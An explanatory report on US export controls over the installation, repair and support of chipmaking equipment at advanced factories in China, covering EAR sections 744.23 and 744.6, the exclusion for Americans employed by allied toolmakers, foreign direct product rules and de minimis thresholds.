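# Catch-all export controls on services and support for foreign semiconductor development

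## What is a catch-all export control, and why does chipmaking depend on services?

An export control is a law that requires people to get a government's permission before they send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Most export controls use a list of products, and an exporter needs a licence for anything on it. A catch-all control instead requires a licence because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with the product, even if the product is as ordinary as a vacuum hose. Since October 2022 the United States has applied this kind of control to factories in China that make advanced computer chips.

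Chip factories also depend on services. Engineers have to assemble the machines, align them and keep them running for years, and much of that work leaves nothing a customs officer could inspect. Export law developed to control things that cross borders. It is much less settled whether a government can use it to stop someone, particularly a foreign citizen, from repairing a machine already in place.

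### How a licence works

The main US export controls are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They cover "dual-use" products (civilian products that also have military uses) and some military products. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, what it is for and who will use it (BIS, *Guidance to Industry on BIS Actions Identifying Transaction Parties of Diversion Risk*, 2024).

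Some shipments qualify for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. For the rest, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence. Depending on its stated policy, BIS either judges the application on its merits or presumes denial unless the applicant shows good reason to approve it. Before refusing, BIS sends the applicant a letter giving its reasons. The refusal follows 45 days after the date of the letter unless BIS accepts the applicant's rebuttal.

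The rules still apply to a product after it has left the United States. Shipping it from one foreign country to another can require a licence, as can transferring it to a new user in the same country. Penalties for violations can be large. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials and its Korean affiliate agreed to pay about $252 million over illegal exports of chipmaking equipment to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), this was the second-highest penalty in the agency's history.

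### Lists and catch-alls

The US list, the Commerce Control List, describes items in technical terms and sorts them into ten categories, including electronics. Products that fall under the EAR but are not on the list are classified as EAR99, and most ship without a licence.

The catch-all rules are in part 744 of the EAR. They can also apply to EAR99 products, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes in *Export due diligence measures highlighted in BIS guidance*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General provisions* for part 744 begin with nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, and several of the rules have nothing to do with chips.

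The US measures of October 2022 used both methods on chipmaking machines. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023), by Gregory Allen and Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the split. BIS listed 11 types of machine because they were useful only for advanced chips, and these needed a licence for any buyer in China. Many more types were "node-agnostic", meaning that factories use them for old and new chips alike. These needed a licence only if the factory receiving them made advanced chips.

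SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, was one example. Its 14-nanometre factories faced a presumption of denial on every kind of machine, while its 28-nanometre factories could still buy node-agnostic machines. An American company could therefore legally ship an etching machine to one SMIC factory but break the law by shipping the same model to another.

The factory rule is section 744.23 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supercomputer, "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*. The version last updated on 25 February 2025 covers any item "subject to the EAR", meaning any item over which the United States claims export jurisdiction, wherever the item is. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the item will be used to develop or produce chips at a facility that carries out advanced production and is in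 China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

No technical minimum applies to these shipments, and no licence exception is available. BIS presumes denial if the customer has its headquarters in China. It presumes approval for customers from the United States and closely allied countries, unless a Chinese company holds a majority stake in them. The factory rule does not cover packaging and testing that leave the chip's technology level unchanged.

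### What the exporter has to know

An exporter cannot watch what happens inside a foreign factory, so the catch-all depends on "knowledge", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines broadly. In the BIS *Definitions of Terms*, as of 11 August 2026, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will become true. Officials can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids facts.

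The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives exporters practical instructions in *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*. An exporter who sees no "red flags", meaning suspicious circumstances, may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to investigate. If a red flag appears, the exporter must ask questions and, if the answers do not explain it, either drop the deal or take it to BIS. Firms may not "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to steer customers away from discussing the end use.

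BIS can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm. This matters for toolmakers because a field engineer who spends weeks inside a factory is likely to learn what it makes.

Several red flags concern servicing. One is a customer who turns down routine installation, training or maintenance, which suggests how normal it is for suppliers to provide them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added eight more red flags in December 2024. They include a request to service a machine that a third party has altered for a more advanced use, and a request to service one that may never have had the licence it needed. Another applies when a bridge or tunnel joins an older factory to an advanced one. BIS treats the two as a single facility unless it has issued an opinion that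 resolves the doubt.

An exporter may know that a shipment is for chip production in China but be unable to tell whether the factory makes advanced chips. Section 744.23 still requires a licence for production equipment, materials, software and technology in the list's electronics category. It does not require one for EAR99 products in that situation, because they are not on the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also issue an is-informed notice, which tells exporters that a stated shipment or activity needs a licence. The notice can go to one company, or to the public through an amendment to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under section 744.23, a notice to one company must come from the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration or at that official's direction. If it is given orally, a written version must follow within two working days. According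 to 2024 BIS guidance, these letters can cover particular items or particular activities of US persons (broadly, Americans, American companies and anyone in the United States). A company that has received no letter must still obey the general rule.

The letters appeal to the government because they are fast. Reuters' *US companies to halt AI chip shipments to China* (2026) describes them as a way around lengthy rule-writing, and reports that the Commerce Department used them in 2022 to restrict shipments by Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA to advanced Chinese factories. The department later turned those restrictions into rules for more companies, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*. That article covers a newer set of letters, from spring 2026, about Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. Their weakness is that each letter binds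 only the company that receives it.

### Which chips count as advanced

The EAR term is "advanced-node integrated circuit". A "node" is a generation of manufacturing technology, and its nanometre figure is more a label than a measurement of any one part of the chip. The thresholds on 11 August 2026 were as follows.

| Type of chip | What it does | When it counts as advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Computes | It belongs to the 16/14-nanometre generation or a later one, or its transistors are non-planar (they rise above the surface instead of lying flat) |
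| NAND | Stores data with the power off | It has 128 or more layers of memory |
| DRAM | Holds data that a processor is working on | Its memory cells are smaller than 0.0026 square micrometres, or it packs in more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, or it has more than 3,000 vertical connections through each die |

A DRAM cell at the limit would be a square about 51 nanometres on a side. The vertical connections matter because manufacturers use them to stack memory dies into the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside AI processors. The original 2022 test for DRAM was a simpler one, an 18-nanometre node, which BIS replaced in the December 2024 rule. Companies had to comply from 31 December 2024. BIS again amended the part of the EAR that holds these definitions on 19 November 2026, but the summary of that rule mentions no change to the thresholds (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing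 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

Governments care about these chips because training and running powerful AI models takes a lot of processing power. The US Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that such models could help China design weapons of mass destruction, build autonomous weapons and make military decisions faster. The same reasoning applies to chipmaking machines, since a country that can make the chips does not have to import them.

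### What happens after a machine arrives

A factory builds a chip in layers on a silicon wafer. Deposition tools lay down thin films, lithography machines print patterns on them with light, and etch tools cut the patterns into the material. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, write in *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026) that a modern 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps. Each pattern must line up with the ones beneath it to within a few nanometres, so a machine that drifts slightly out of adjustment can spoil many wafers.

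Suppliers of chipmaking machines stay involved long after the sale. Fedasiuk and Torres report that immersion DUV machines, which use deep ultraviolet light to print through a layer of purified water, need specialised maintenance about every six months. ASML, the Dutch company that ships around 90 per cent of these machines, often does the work on site in China. Fedasiuk and Torres want governments to stop this servicing, but they do not estimate how long a machine would run without it.

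In its October 2023 equipment rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also noted that equipment exporters typically keep staff on site to help operate the machines. It was responding to a member of the public who feared that Chinese factories would quietly resell their production lines to military manufacturers. BIS was counting the suppliers' staff as a safeguard, so a ban on servicing would also reduce what the government can learn about the factories.

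How export law treats this work depends on the word "item". BIS defines an item as a commodity, software or technology, and services are not in the definition. "Technology", however, is a wide term. It means information necessary to develop, produce, operate, install, maintain or repair something, and it can be spoken as well as written. A repair manual is technology, and so is an engineer's explanation of the same repair to the factory's staff. Doing the repair without explaining it is labour. Sorting the usual services by these definitions gives roughly this result:

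| Service | What moves to the factory as an item | What is only labour or advice |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Assembly instructions, and any software the engineers load | Putting the machine together, connecting it and testing it |
| Calibration and routine maintenance | Often nothing, unless the engineer hands over or explains the procedure | Measuring, cleaning and realigning |
| Spare parts | The part | Fitting it |
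| Software updates | The new software, and any key that unlocks it | Running the update |
| Process tuning | Settings and methods that the factory needs for production | Adjusting the machine without passing on the method, or giving a general opinion |
| Remote diagnosis | Repair instructions or software sent back to the factory | Reading the machine's data and judging that a part is failing |
| Training | The know-how that the course teaches | Very little |

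A supplier needs a licence for an entry in the middle column only if the part, program or know-how is subject to the EAR and either the list or a catch-all applies to it. Item controls can also cover software keys. Since December 2024 the EAR has expressly classified a key together with the software or hardware it unlocks, including a key that only renews an existing licence to use the product. A supplier can therefore need the government's permission to renew a subscription to a program that has been on the factory's computers for years.

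Process tuning and remote diagnosis are the hardest to classify. An engineer who tells a factory to change a gas flow by a specific amount may be passing on information necessary for production, which counts as technology. If the same engineer logs in and changes the setting without explanation, the factory benefits but learns much less. The classification depends on what information the engineer conveys, which can be difficult to prove after a long telephone call.

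To cover what is in the right-hand column, a government needs a control on activities, which requires a licence for certain kinds of work whether or not any item moves. The EAR contains one for US persons. Consider an engineer who visits an advanced factory in China with a replacement part, a laptop of diagnostic software and a repair manual. If those items are subject to the EAR, section 744.23 applies to supplying them, regardless of the engineer's nationality. It does not cover the work of fitting the part and realigning the machine. The separate rule on US persons can cover that work if the engineer is American. It does not apply to a Dutch or South Korean engineer who has no US residence status and works outside the United States, because that engineer is not a US person.

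## What help may Americans not give to advanced chip factories in China?

Section 744.6 of the EAR can stop the American engineer but not the Dutch one, because it restricts what US persons do, even when the work involves no American product. The text in force on 13 August 2026 appears under *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* in the eCFR, the US government's continuously updated online copy of its regulations. BIS had last amended the section in January 2025.

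The section bans almost any kind of help with certain weapons or with foreign military intelligence. Since October 2022 it has also contained a notice that US persons need a licence for a few kinds of work for Chinese chip factories. This requirement can apply even to an engineer who knows of no link to any weapon.

### Who is a US person?

The definition covers US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", who are mainly refugees and people granted asylum. It also covers companies and other organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States, whatever their nationality.

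A branch is legally part of the company that runs it, but a subsidiary is a separate company. If an American toolmaker incorporates a subsidiary in China, the subsidiary is not a US person, although any Americans who work there are. Location can also determine whether someone is a US person. A Japanese engineer who diagnoses a fault in a Shanghai factory over a video link is a US person if she makes the call from Oregon, but not if she makes it from Tokyo.

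### What counts as support?

A US person needs a licence to "support" nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, or complete plants for making certain chemical-weapon ingredients. The countries covered depend on the weapon. For example, the requirement applies worldwide for chemical and biological weapons, but only to listed countries for missiles. US persons also need a licence to support military intelligence in China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela and several other countries.

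BIS defines support as any of these acts:

- shipping or sending an item that is not subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, knowing that it will serve one of those purposes
- transferring such an item within a foreign country, with the same knowledge
- facilitating such a shipment or transfer
- performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of those purposes

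The shipping and transfer clauses exclude items subject to the EAR because other sections of part 744 already cover them. The services clause is the widest. BIS gives servicing, financing, transporting and negotiating as examples. The clause applies even when no item moves, so an American consultant would need a licence to help a Chinese missile plant cut its defect rate.

Many companies worried about the term "facilitating" because the regulations do not define it. In its October 2023 equipment rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) explained that facilitating means making a shipment or transfer easier by helping to bring it about. Legal and regulatory advice does not count as facilitating.

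### What needs a licence at a chip factory?

The chip notice uses only part of that definition. It applies to US persons who authorise or carry out a delivery, or who service an item. Servicing includes installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing. One commenter asked BIS whether the notice also covered "any contract, service or employment" that helps an advanced factory. BIS replied that its published guidance listed every act covered by the chip notice, but not every act covered by the weapons ban.

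The notice sets three licence requirements, all for activity in China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

| Situation | Items covered | When servicing needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| The US person knows that the factory makes advanced chips | Any item not subject to the EAR | Always |
| The US person knows that the factory makes chips, but not whether they are advanced | Items not subject to the EAR that match the control list's entries for chipmaking equipment, materials, software or technology | Always |
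| The item is one of certain specified machines, or related software or technology, whoever the user is | Those items, if not subject to the EAR | Only at a factory that makes advanced chips |

The requirements that depend on the factory apply only if its owner, or the owner's ultimate parent, has its headquarters in one of those countries. They therefore do not cover a South Korean company's factory in China, although section 744.23 still applies to items that suppliers send there. The requirement for specified machines applies whoever owns the factory. Under it, a US person may need a licence to deliver a foreign-made machine to an older factory, but not to repair the machine once it is there.

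"Factory" here means the whole building. If one production line makes advanced chips, the notice also covers help with older chips on another line in the same building. The notice does not cover sites that only design or develop chips, or the packaging and testing that section 744.23 also excludes.

The notice has a gap because it covers only items that are not subject to the EAR. Suppose an American service company realigns a machine at an advanced factory without supplying any parts, software or know-how. If the machine is Dutch and outside US jurisdiction, the company needs a licence. If the machine came from California, it is normally subject to the EAR, so the servicing clause does not cover it. Other rules may still apply. Section 744.23 covers any part or technology that the company supplies, and a separate prohibition restricts the servicing of items involved in export violations.

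It is less clear when the notice covers advice. The notice can apply if an American passes on know-how that counts as technology. An American who only operates a machine or gives a general opinion is neither delivering nor servicing anything. The notice also excludes work that is not directly related to providing or servicing specific items for advanced chips. Some process tuning on a factory floor may therefore need no licence, but it would be risky for an engineer to rely on this without asking BIS.

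Office work is mostly allowed. BIS's list of tasks that are not facilitation includes IT support, human resources, order processing, invoicing, and passing a business opportunity to a colleague who is not a US person, provided that administrative or clerical staff do them only to carry out somebody else's decision. However, a manager's decision about whether a shipment goes ahead is itself a covered act. BIS suggested that Americans at multinational companies could comply by excluding themselves from restricted work, which can then go ahead without them.

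No licence exception is available. BIS presumes denial for most applications that involve Chinese factories, but it decides case by case if an item that does not need a licence under the notice does the same job. In October 2023 it described a presumption of approval where a foreign-made equivalent was available, so the August 2026 text is stricter. Reviewers also consider the level of technology, the customer, the applicant's compliance plan and any existing contract.

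### How did a weapons rule come to cover chips?

BIS first restricted this kind of help in August 1991 under the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which was meant to stop Americans from contributing to foreign nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes, including by transporting goods for them. In November 1994 Executive Order 12938 directed BIS to keep regulating these activities. The controls applied even if no item subject to the EAR was involved, as BIS noted in a later proposal (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

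Congress wrote the policy into law in August 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The Act directs the President to control US persons' activities anywhere in the world in connection with nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants that make chemical-weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects and foreign military intelligence services, but it does not mention chips.

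BIS carried out part of this in a rule issued in January 2021, which took effect that March (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). The rule added military intelligence to the restricted uses and made several changes that later mattered for chip factories. It replaced the words "export" and "reexport" with "shipping" and "transmitting" to make clear that it covered foreign items outside the EAR. It also required US persons to get a licence for work that would "support" a weapons programme, whereas previously they had needed one only for work that would "directly assist" it.

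In the same rule, BIS replaced the word "use" with a list of six activities, any one of which is enough to trigger the restriction: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing. The EAR define "use" as all six together, so an American who only did repairs could previously argue that the restriction on helping with the use of a weapon did not apply.

BIS released the chip notice on 7 October 2022, and its change to section 744.6 took effect on 12 October, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary, *U.S. New Export Controls on China* (2022). ECRA exempts such rules from the usual requirement to consult the public in advance. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) estimated that the notice's first provision would bring in only five more licence applications a year. That number is a poor guide to the notice's effect, because companies facing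 a presumption of denial may stop the work rather than apply, and toolmakers did withdraw American staff from Chinese factories in October 2022.

BIS extended the notice to Macau in January 2023. The equipment rule of October 2023, which took effect on 17 November, reduced nine overlapping paragraphs to three and widened their scope to all countries under a US arms embargo. It also added to the regulations some guidance that BIS had previously published only on its website, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted. For foreign toolmakers, the most important change was a new exclusion for their American employees.

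### Can Americans at ASML or Tokyo Electron still do this work?

Under the October 2022 notice, an American at ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan was as restricted as one at a company in California, even if the machine they worked on was outside US jurisdiction. A foreign toolmaker could continue servicing Chinese factories as long as it kept its American employees away from the work.

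The 2023 exclusion reversed this. The chip notice no longer applies to an individual US person who works for a company headquartered in the United States or in one of a group of partner countries that includes the Netherlands and Japan. The exclusion does not cover companies majority-owned by an entity headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The table shows how this works for a foreign-made machine, not subject to the EAR, at a Chinese-owned factory that makes advanced chips.

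| Who services the machine | Licence needed under the chip notice? |
|---|---|
| An American employed by ASML or Tokyo Electron | No |
| The same American, freelancing for the Chinese factory | Yes |
| An American employed by a Chinese toolmaker | Yes |
| A service company formed under US law | Yes, because the exclusion covers individuals, not companies |
| A Dutch engineer working from the Netherlands, with no US residence status | No, because the engineer is not a US person |

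The exclusion therefore does not exempt American toolmakers. An engineer at such a firm may be personally excluded, but the firm is itself a US person and still needs a licence for covered work. The same is true of a US-incorporated subsidiary of ASML. The exclusion also does not affect the weapons ban. An American at ASML who knew that a factory was making guidance chips for missiles would still need a licence to help it.

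BIS said it made the exclusion because the original notice imposed a compliance burden and discouraged companies from employing Americans. It also said that allied governments "maintain or may establish appropriate controls" for the affected work. That is a reasonable division of labour if those governments act, but the exclusion applies whether or not they do. An American at ASML, for example, is exempt from the chip notice even if the Dutch government does not restrict the same repair.

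The current rule limits what Washington can do about foreign servicing, because employing Americans no longer subjects a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker's service teams to the chip notice. BIS could remove the exclusion, but the toolmakers could then replace the Americans with other staff, as they did in 2022. Removing it would therefore hurt most where no colleague can match a particular American's skills.

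### Does a law about weapons really cover chip factories?

BIS can inform US persons that an activity "could involve" support for one of the banned purposes. In October 2022 it used this power to announce, in a public is-informed notice, that work connected with advanced chip production in China could involve support for weapons of mass destruction.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) linked advanced chips to weapons by arguing that they process data faster and store more of it, which helps with modelling nuclear explosions and simulating missiles. It also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately removes the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, so an engineer in a Chinese factory often cannot tell what its chips are for. Under the ordinary weapons ban, a US person who did not know the chips' use would usually not need a licence, so BIS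 required one even where the person could not determine the precise use.

There is a decent textual argument for this. ECRA authorises controls on activities that "may support" the listed weapons, which is much easier to show than that they do support them. Its general clause also allows the Commerce Secretary to take other lawful action needed to carry out the Act. In practice, a rule that depended on the engineer's knowledge would be easiest to evade in a country whose government wanted to hide military production inside civilian factories.

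There is also evidence about weapons, although it only partly supports the notice. BIS pointed to Chinese organisations that it had restricted in 2015 because of supercomputers believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities. One of them, the National University of Defense Technology, had built its Tianhe machines with American processors. This shows that advanced chips are useful in weapons work, but not that a particular Chinese factory was making them for that purpose.

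The main objection is that the argument has no obvious limit. Weapons programmes also need steel, electricity and ordinary software. If a product only has to be potentially useful to them, the list of weapons in ECRA does little to limit which industries BIS can regulate. Congress could have put advanced chips on the list and did not. The link to weapons is weakest in the requirement for specified machines, because for deliveries it applies regardless of who the user is or what the machine will make.

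A commenter on the October 2022 rule objected that allied countries had held similar weapons-based powers for decades, but none had told its citizens that helping an advanced chip factory in China could by itself amount to helping with weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it had adjusted the rule so that Americans could work for companies in allied countries (the exclusion described above), but it did not answer the legal point.

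That exclusion makes the weapons rationale look weaker. If repairing a machine at an advanced factory could support a nuclear programme, the danger is the same when the engineer's employer is Dutch. BIS can reply that the Dutch government is well placed to control a Dutch company, and that the United States need not regulate everything it can. These are good policy reasons, but they treat the rule as a way to slow Chinese chipmaking in cooperation with allies rather than to stop individual Americans from contributing to weapons.

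On balance, the reading is defensible for factories known to make advanced chips, mainly because of the words "may support". It is weaker for a machine delivered to a factory that makes only older chips. A clear reference to advanced chipmaking in the statute would settle the matter for US persons, but would not by itself establish whether BIS could regulate foreign nationals, since this part of ECRA is about the activities of US persons.

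### What would the 2024 proposals have added?

Congress widened the list in December 2022, two months after the chip notice, by adding users rather than technologies. Section 5589(b) of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2023 replaced "foreign military intelligence services" with "foreign military, security, or intelligence services". BIS could now restrict help for ordinary army units and police forces, as well as for military intelligence services.

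BIS announced proposals to use this power on 25 July 2024, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Restrictions on U.S. Persons’ Support for Foreign Military* (2024). The main Federal Register proposal would require licences for US persons who support:

- military users from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries
- "military-production activities" in such countries, including the development or production of some dual-use products for the armed forces
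- intelligence services, civilian as well as military, from 45 countries

In one of BIS's examples, a US person might need a licence to help an electronics company develop certain integrated circuits that a targeted country's armed forces had ordered. The military order would trigger the requirement, however advanced the chips were. A Chinese factory making older chips for military radios could therefore be covered, even though the existing chip notice largely does not cover such factories. Another example is basic repair of equipment that a military user owns.

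The proposal would also cover some people whom the 2023 exclusion exempts. That exclusion applies only to the chip notice, and the new restrictions would be added alongside the weapons ban. Unless BIS extended the exclusion, an American at Tokyo Electron could need a licence to help produce chips for the Chinese armed forces, but only if she knew about the military connection. The chip notice would therefore remain the stronger tool for factories that keep their customers secret.

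BIS proposed exceptions for administrative services, routine work by shipping lines and airlines, and activities involving published information or fundamental research. A companion proposal in the Federal Register (2024) covered foreign security services and would add controls on facial recognition technology. Comments on both were due on 27 September 2024, but BIS later moved the deadline for the security proposal to 15 October in the Federal Register notice *Export Administration Regulations* (2024).

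As of 13 August 2026, BIS had not put the military and intelligence proposal into force, and the relevant paragraph of section 744.6 still covered only military intelligence. The December 2022 amendment gives BIS the power to control help to ordinary foreign armed forces, but BIS had not yet used that power in this section. The chip notice still referred to weapons of mass destruction.

### Does the rule cover help with training AI models?

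On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied similar reasoning to people who use the finished chips. Its *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated* (2025) concerns access to advanced chips for training AI models. BIS had concluded that such access could enable military-intelligence and weapons uses in China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries.

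Most of the statement is about chips, such as exports to foreign cloud companies that train models for Chinese customers, but one of its examples is about support from US persons. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's summary, a US person may need a licence to provide support through a contract, service or employment if they know it will assist such training. The requirement also depends on the person knowing that the model has a weapons or military-intelligence use or user.

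The control therefore applies to an American engineer who services a foreign-made machine for an advanced Chinese factory if he knows what kind of factory it is, unless the employee exclusion covers him. The statement's example applies to an American engineer who helps a Chinese company train an ordinary customer-service model only if he knows of a military-intelligence or weapons connection.

The statement also has less legal weight than the chip notice. *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded*, an analysis by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes the May 2025 documents as guidance and not official rules. As of 13 August 2026, BIS had not added a paragraph on AI training to section 744.6, so the section could restrict such help only through the general ban on supporting weapons and military intelligence, or through a notice to a particular person.

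## How can US rules already reach a foreign engineer?

A Dutch engineer who works outside the United States is not a US person, so section 744.6 does not apply to her. Other parts of the EAR can still apply, regardless of her nationality, to the machine she repairs, the spare parts she brings or the software on her laptop.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 734* sets out the limits of US jurisdiction. As of 17 August 2026, BIS claimed jurisdiction over every item in the United States, US-made items anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items with an American connection. It claimed jurisdiction over only two kinds of activity, those of US persons that section 744.6 restricts and those that an order under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) forbids. Such an order can bind foreigners. BIS's *Part 736* describes denial orders, which take away a company's export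 privileges and can also restrict what other people do with that company.

Unless it has issued an order, BIS needs an item that is subject to the EAR before it can restrict a foreign engineer's work.

### How can a Dutch machine be subject to US law?

US-made items are the simple case because they remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. If a Dutch toolmaker ships an American valve from its warehouse in the Netherlands to China, the shipment counts as a reexport, and the company may need a US licence even though no American is involved.

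The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to some items that have never been in the United States. It makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if US technology, software or equipment played a specified part in its production. The rule has several versions, each covering different products and customers. BIS added two for chipmaking equipment in December 2024, after finding that Chinese companies were still buying foreign machines that relied on US technology. Companies had to comply from 31 December.

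One of the new rules applies countrywide, and the other depends on the customer. The second rule at first covered only companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List at the same time, according to the law firm Blank Rome (2024), and gave 16 companies the Footnote 5 mark. In January 2025 BIS extended the customer-based rule to factories it had not listed. The table shows both rules as of 17 August 2026.

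| | Countrywide rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-made goods | A group of advanced chipmaking machines, including some deep ultraviolet lithography machines | Most other chipmaking equipment on the control list, and some specially designed parts |
| Customers | Anyone in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo | Footnote 5 companies, and any factory in those countries that makes advanced logic or DRAM chips |

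The Footnote 5 rule does not cover an unlisted factory that makes only NAND memory, even if its chips count as advanced. Both rules also require a link to the United States, which can take any of these forms:

- specified US technology or software directly produced the machine
- the machine came from a factory, or from essential production equipment, that such technology or software produced
- the machine contains a part from such a factory

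The link through parts is by far the broadest, because almost every modern machine contains computer chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded from supply-chain data that US tools are so common in chip factories that it could presume any chip was made with at least one of them. It treats even a single chip in a machine as a red flag that the EAR may apply. A Dutch lithography machine with a Taiwanese chip in its controller may therefore be subject to the EAR even if it contains no American parts.

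The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a direct product as the immediate product of technology or software, "including processes and services". But both of the new rules apply only to commodities, meaning physical goods, in specified categories. They do not cover labour or advice, such as repairs by a Dutch engineer who learned her trade from American manuals. They also do not cover foreign-made software and know-how, though some other direct product rules do.

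### Which countries are exempt?

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Under the countrywide rule, a company needs no licence to ship a machine from a country on a BIS list of partners, or from one with its own equivalent controls. This exemption does not cover a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS explained that the listed governments belong to multilateral export control groups and have the authority to control the important machines themselves.

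According to the regulations, Japan put immersion lithography machines and other advanced equipment under its own export controls in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same in September 2024. A Dutch exporter of an immersion machine should qualify for the exemption because of the Dutch controls, whether or not it also qualifies through the list.

The exemptions in the Footnote 5 rule are more complicated. They depend on where the shipment starts as well as where the company has its headquarters. For a company from a listed partner country, they work roughly like this:

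| Where the item starts | When the company needs a US licence |
|---|---|
| A listed partner country | Generally never |
| A country outside Country Group A:5, a BIS group of close partners | Only for items in category 3B993 |
| Inside China | Only for items in category 3B993, and only if the item's user or use changes |

Category 3B993 includes some immersion lithography machines. Since January 2025 it has also included components and accessories specially designed for equipment in the category, so it can cover spare parts. A toolmaker might be able to send a component from Europe to a Chinese factory without a US licence, but need one to supply the same component from a warehouse in China.

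According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, if a company exports a machine to a Chinese warehouse for a particular factory, later moving it to that factory is not a transfer and needs no new licence. That example does not fit a warehouse of general spare parts, because the toolmaker may not know which factory will need a part until something breaks.

The exemptions also apply only to exports from partner countries, so they do not cover a machine's later resale within China. If a Chinese factory sells its Dutch lithography machine to an advanced factory elsewhere in China, the seller appears to need a BIS licence, even though the Dutch manufacturer did not need one for the original sale. Selling without that licence can also affect the Dutch manufacturer's engineers, because a separate prohibition covers work on machines involved in violations.

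BIS has tried to stop Chinese companies from using the exemptions through foreign subsidiaries. Since January 2025, a supplier with a Chinese parent has needed a licence for the full range of goods under the Footnote 5 rule, wherever it ships from.

Entity List restrictions could also reach more customers. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that would extend them to companies at least 50 per cent owned by listed companies. BIS suspended the rule that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule takes effect, a toolmaker will have to check who owns a factory as well as whether the factory is listed.

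### How much American content is too much?

The de minimis rule makes some foreign-made items subject to the EAR because of the American parts inside them. For exports to China, the threshold is normally 25 per cent of the item's value. It is 10 per cent for a few heavily restricted countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security calculates the percentage by dividing the value of the controlled US content by the value of the whole item. An item exactly at the threshold is still exempt. Companies must use fair market values without depreciation and keep a record of the calculation. Content counts only if it would need a licence for export to the destination country, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *De minimis Calculations*. If an American valve could go to China without a licence, the toolmaker can leave it out.

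Spare parts are more likely than whole machines to exceed the 25 per cent threshold. Suppose a module worth 400,000 euros contains controlled American parts worth 120,000 euros. Those parts make up 30 per cent of the module's value, so the toolmaker cannot rely on the allowance when it ships the module as a spare. If the same module is inside a new machine worth 50 million euros, the American parts make up only 0.24 per cent of the shipment's value.

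Some chipmaking equipment gets no allowance. One provision removes it for certain immersion lithography machines for making advanced logic chips, unless the country that first exported the machine has put it on a control list. The Netherlands and Japan have both done so, so the provision has little effect on their toolmakers.

In December 2024 BIS added two more zero thresholds to match the new direct product rules. They apply if the equipment contains a US-made chip of any value from the electronics, computer or telecommunications categories of the control list, so a five-euro American chip can make an entire module subject to the EAR. An American lens has no effect under these provisions, however expensive it is. The zero threshold for the countrywide group of machines does not apply to exporters who qualify for the partner exemption.

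### When do software and know-how need a licence?

US-made software gets no de minimis allowance if a company sends it separately from the hardware. If the software ships with a machine and the manufacturer has configured it for that machine, the company can sometimes count it as part of the machine. This applies only to EAR99 software and software controlled solely for anti-terrorism reasons. A US-made program may therefore need no separate licence when it arrives inside a new Dutch machine, but need one when an engineer brings an update two years later.

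If BIS adds a factory to the Entity List after a software sale, a new key for the same program can need a licence even if the original key did not. This rule does not cover a key that only switches on a dormant function, although switching it on may change how BIS classifies the product.

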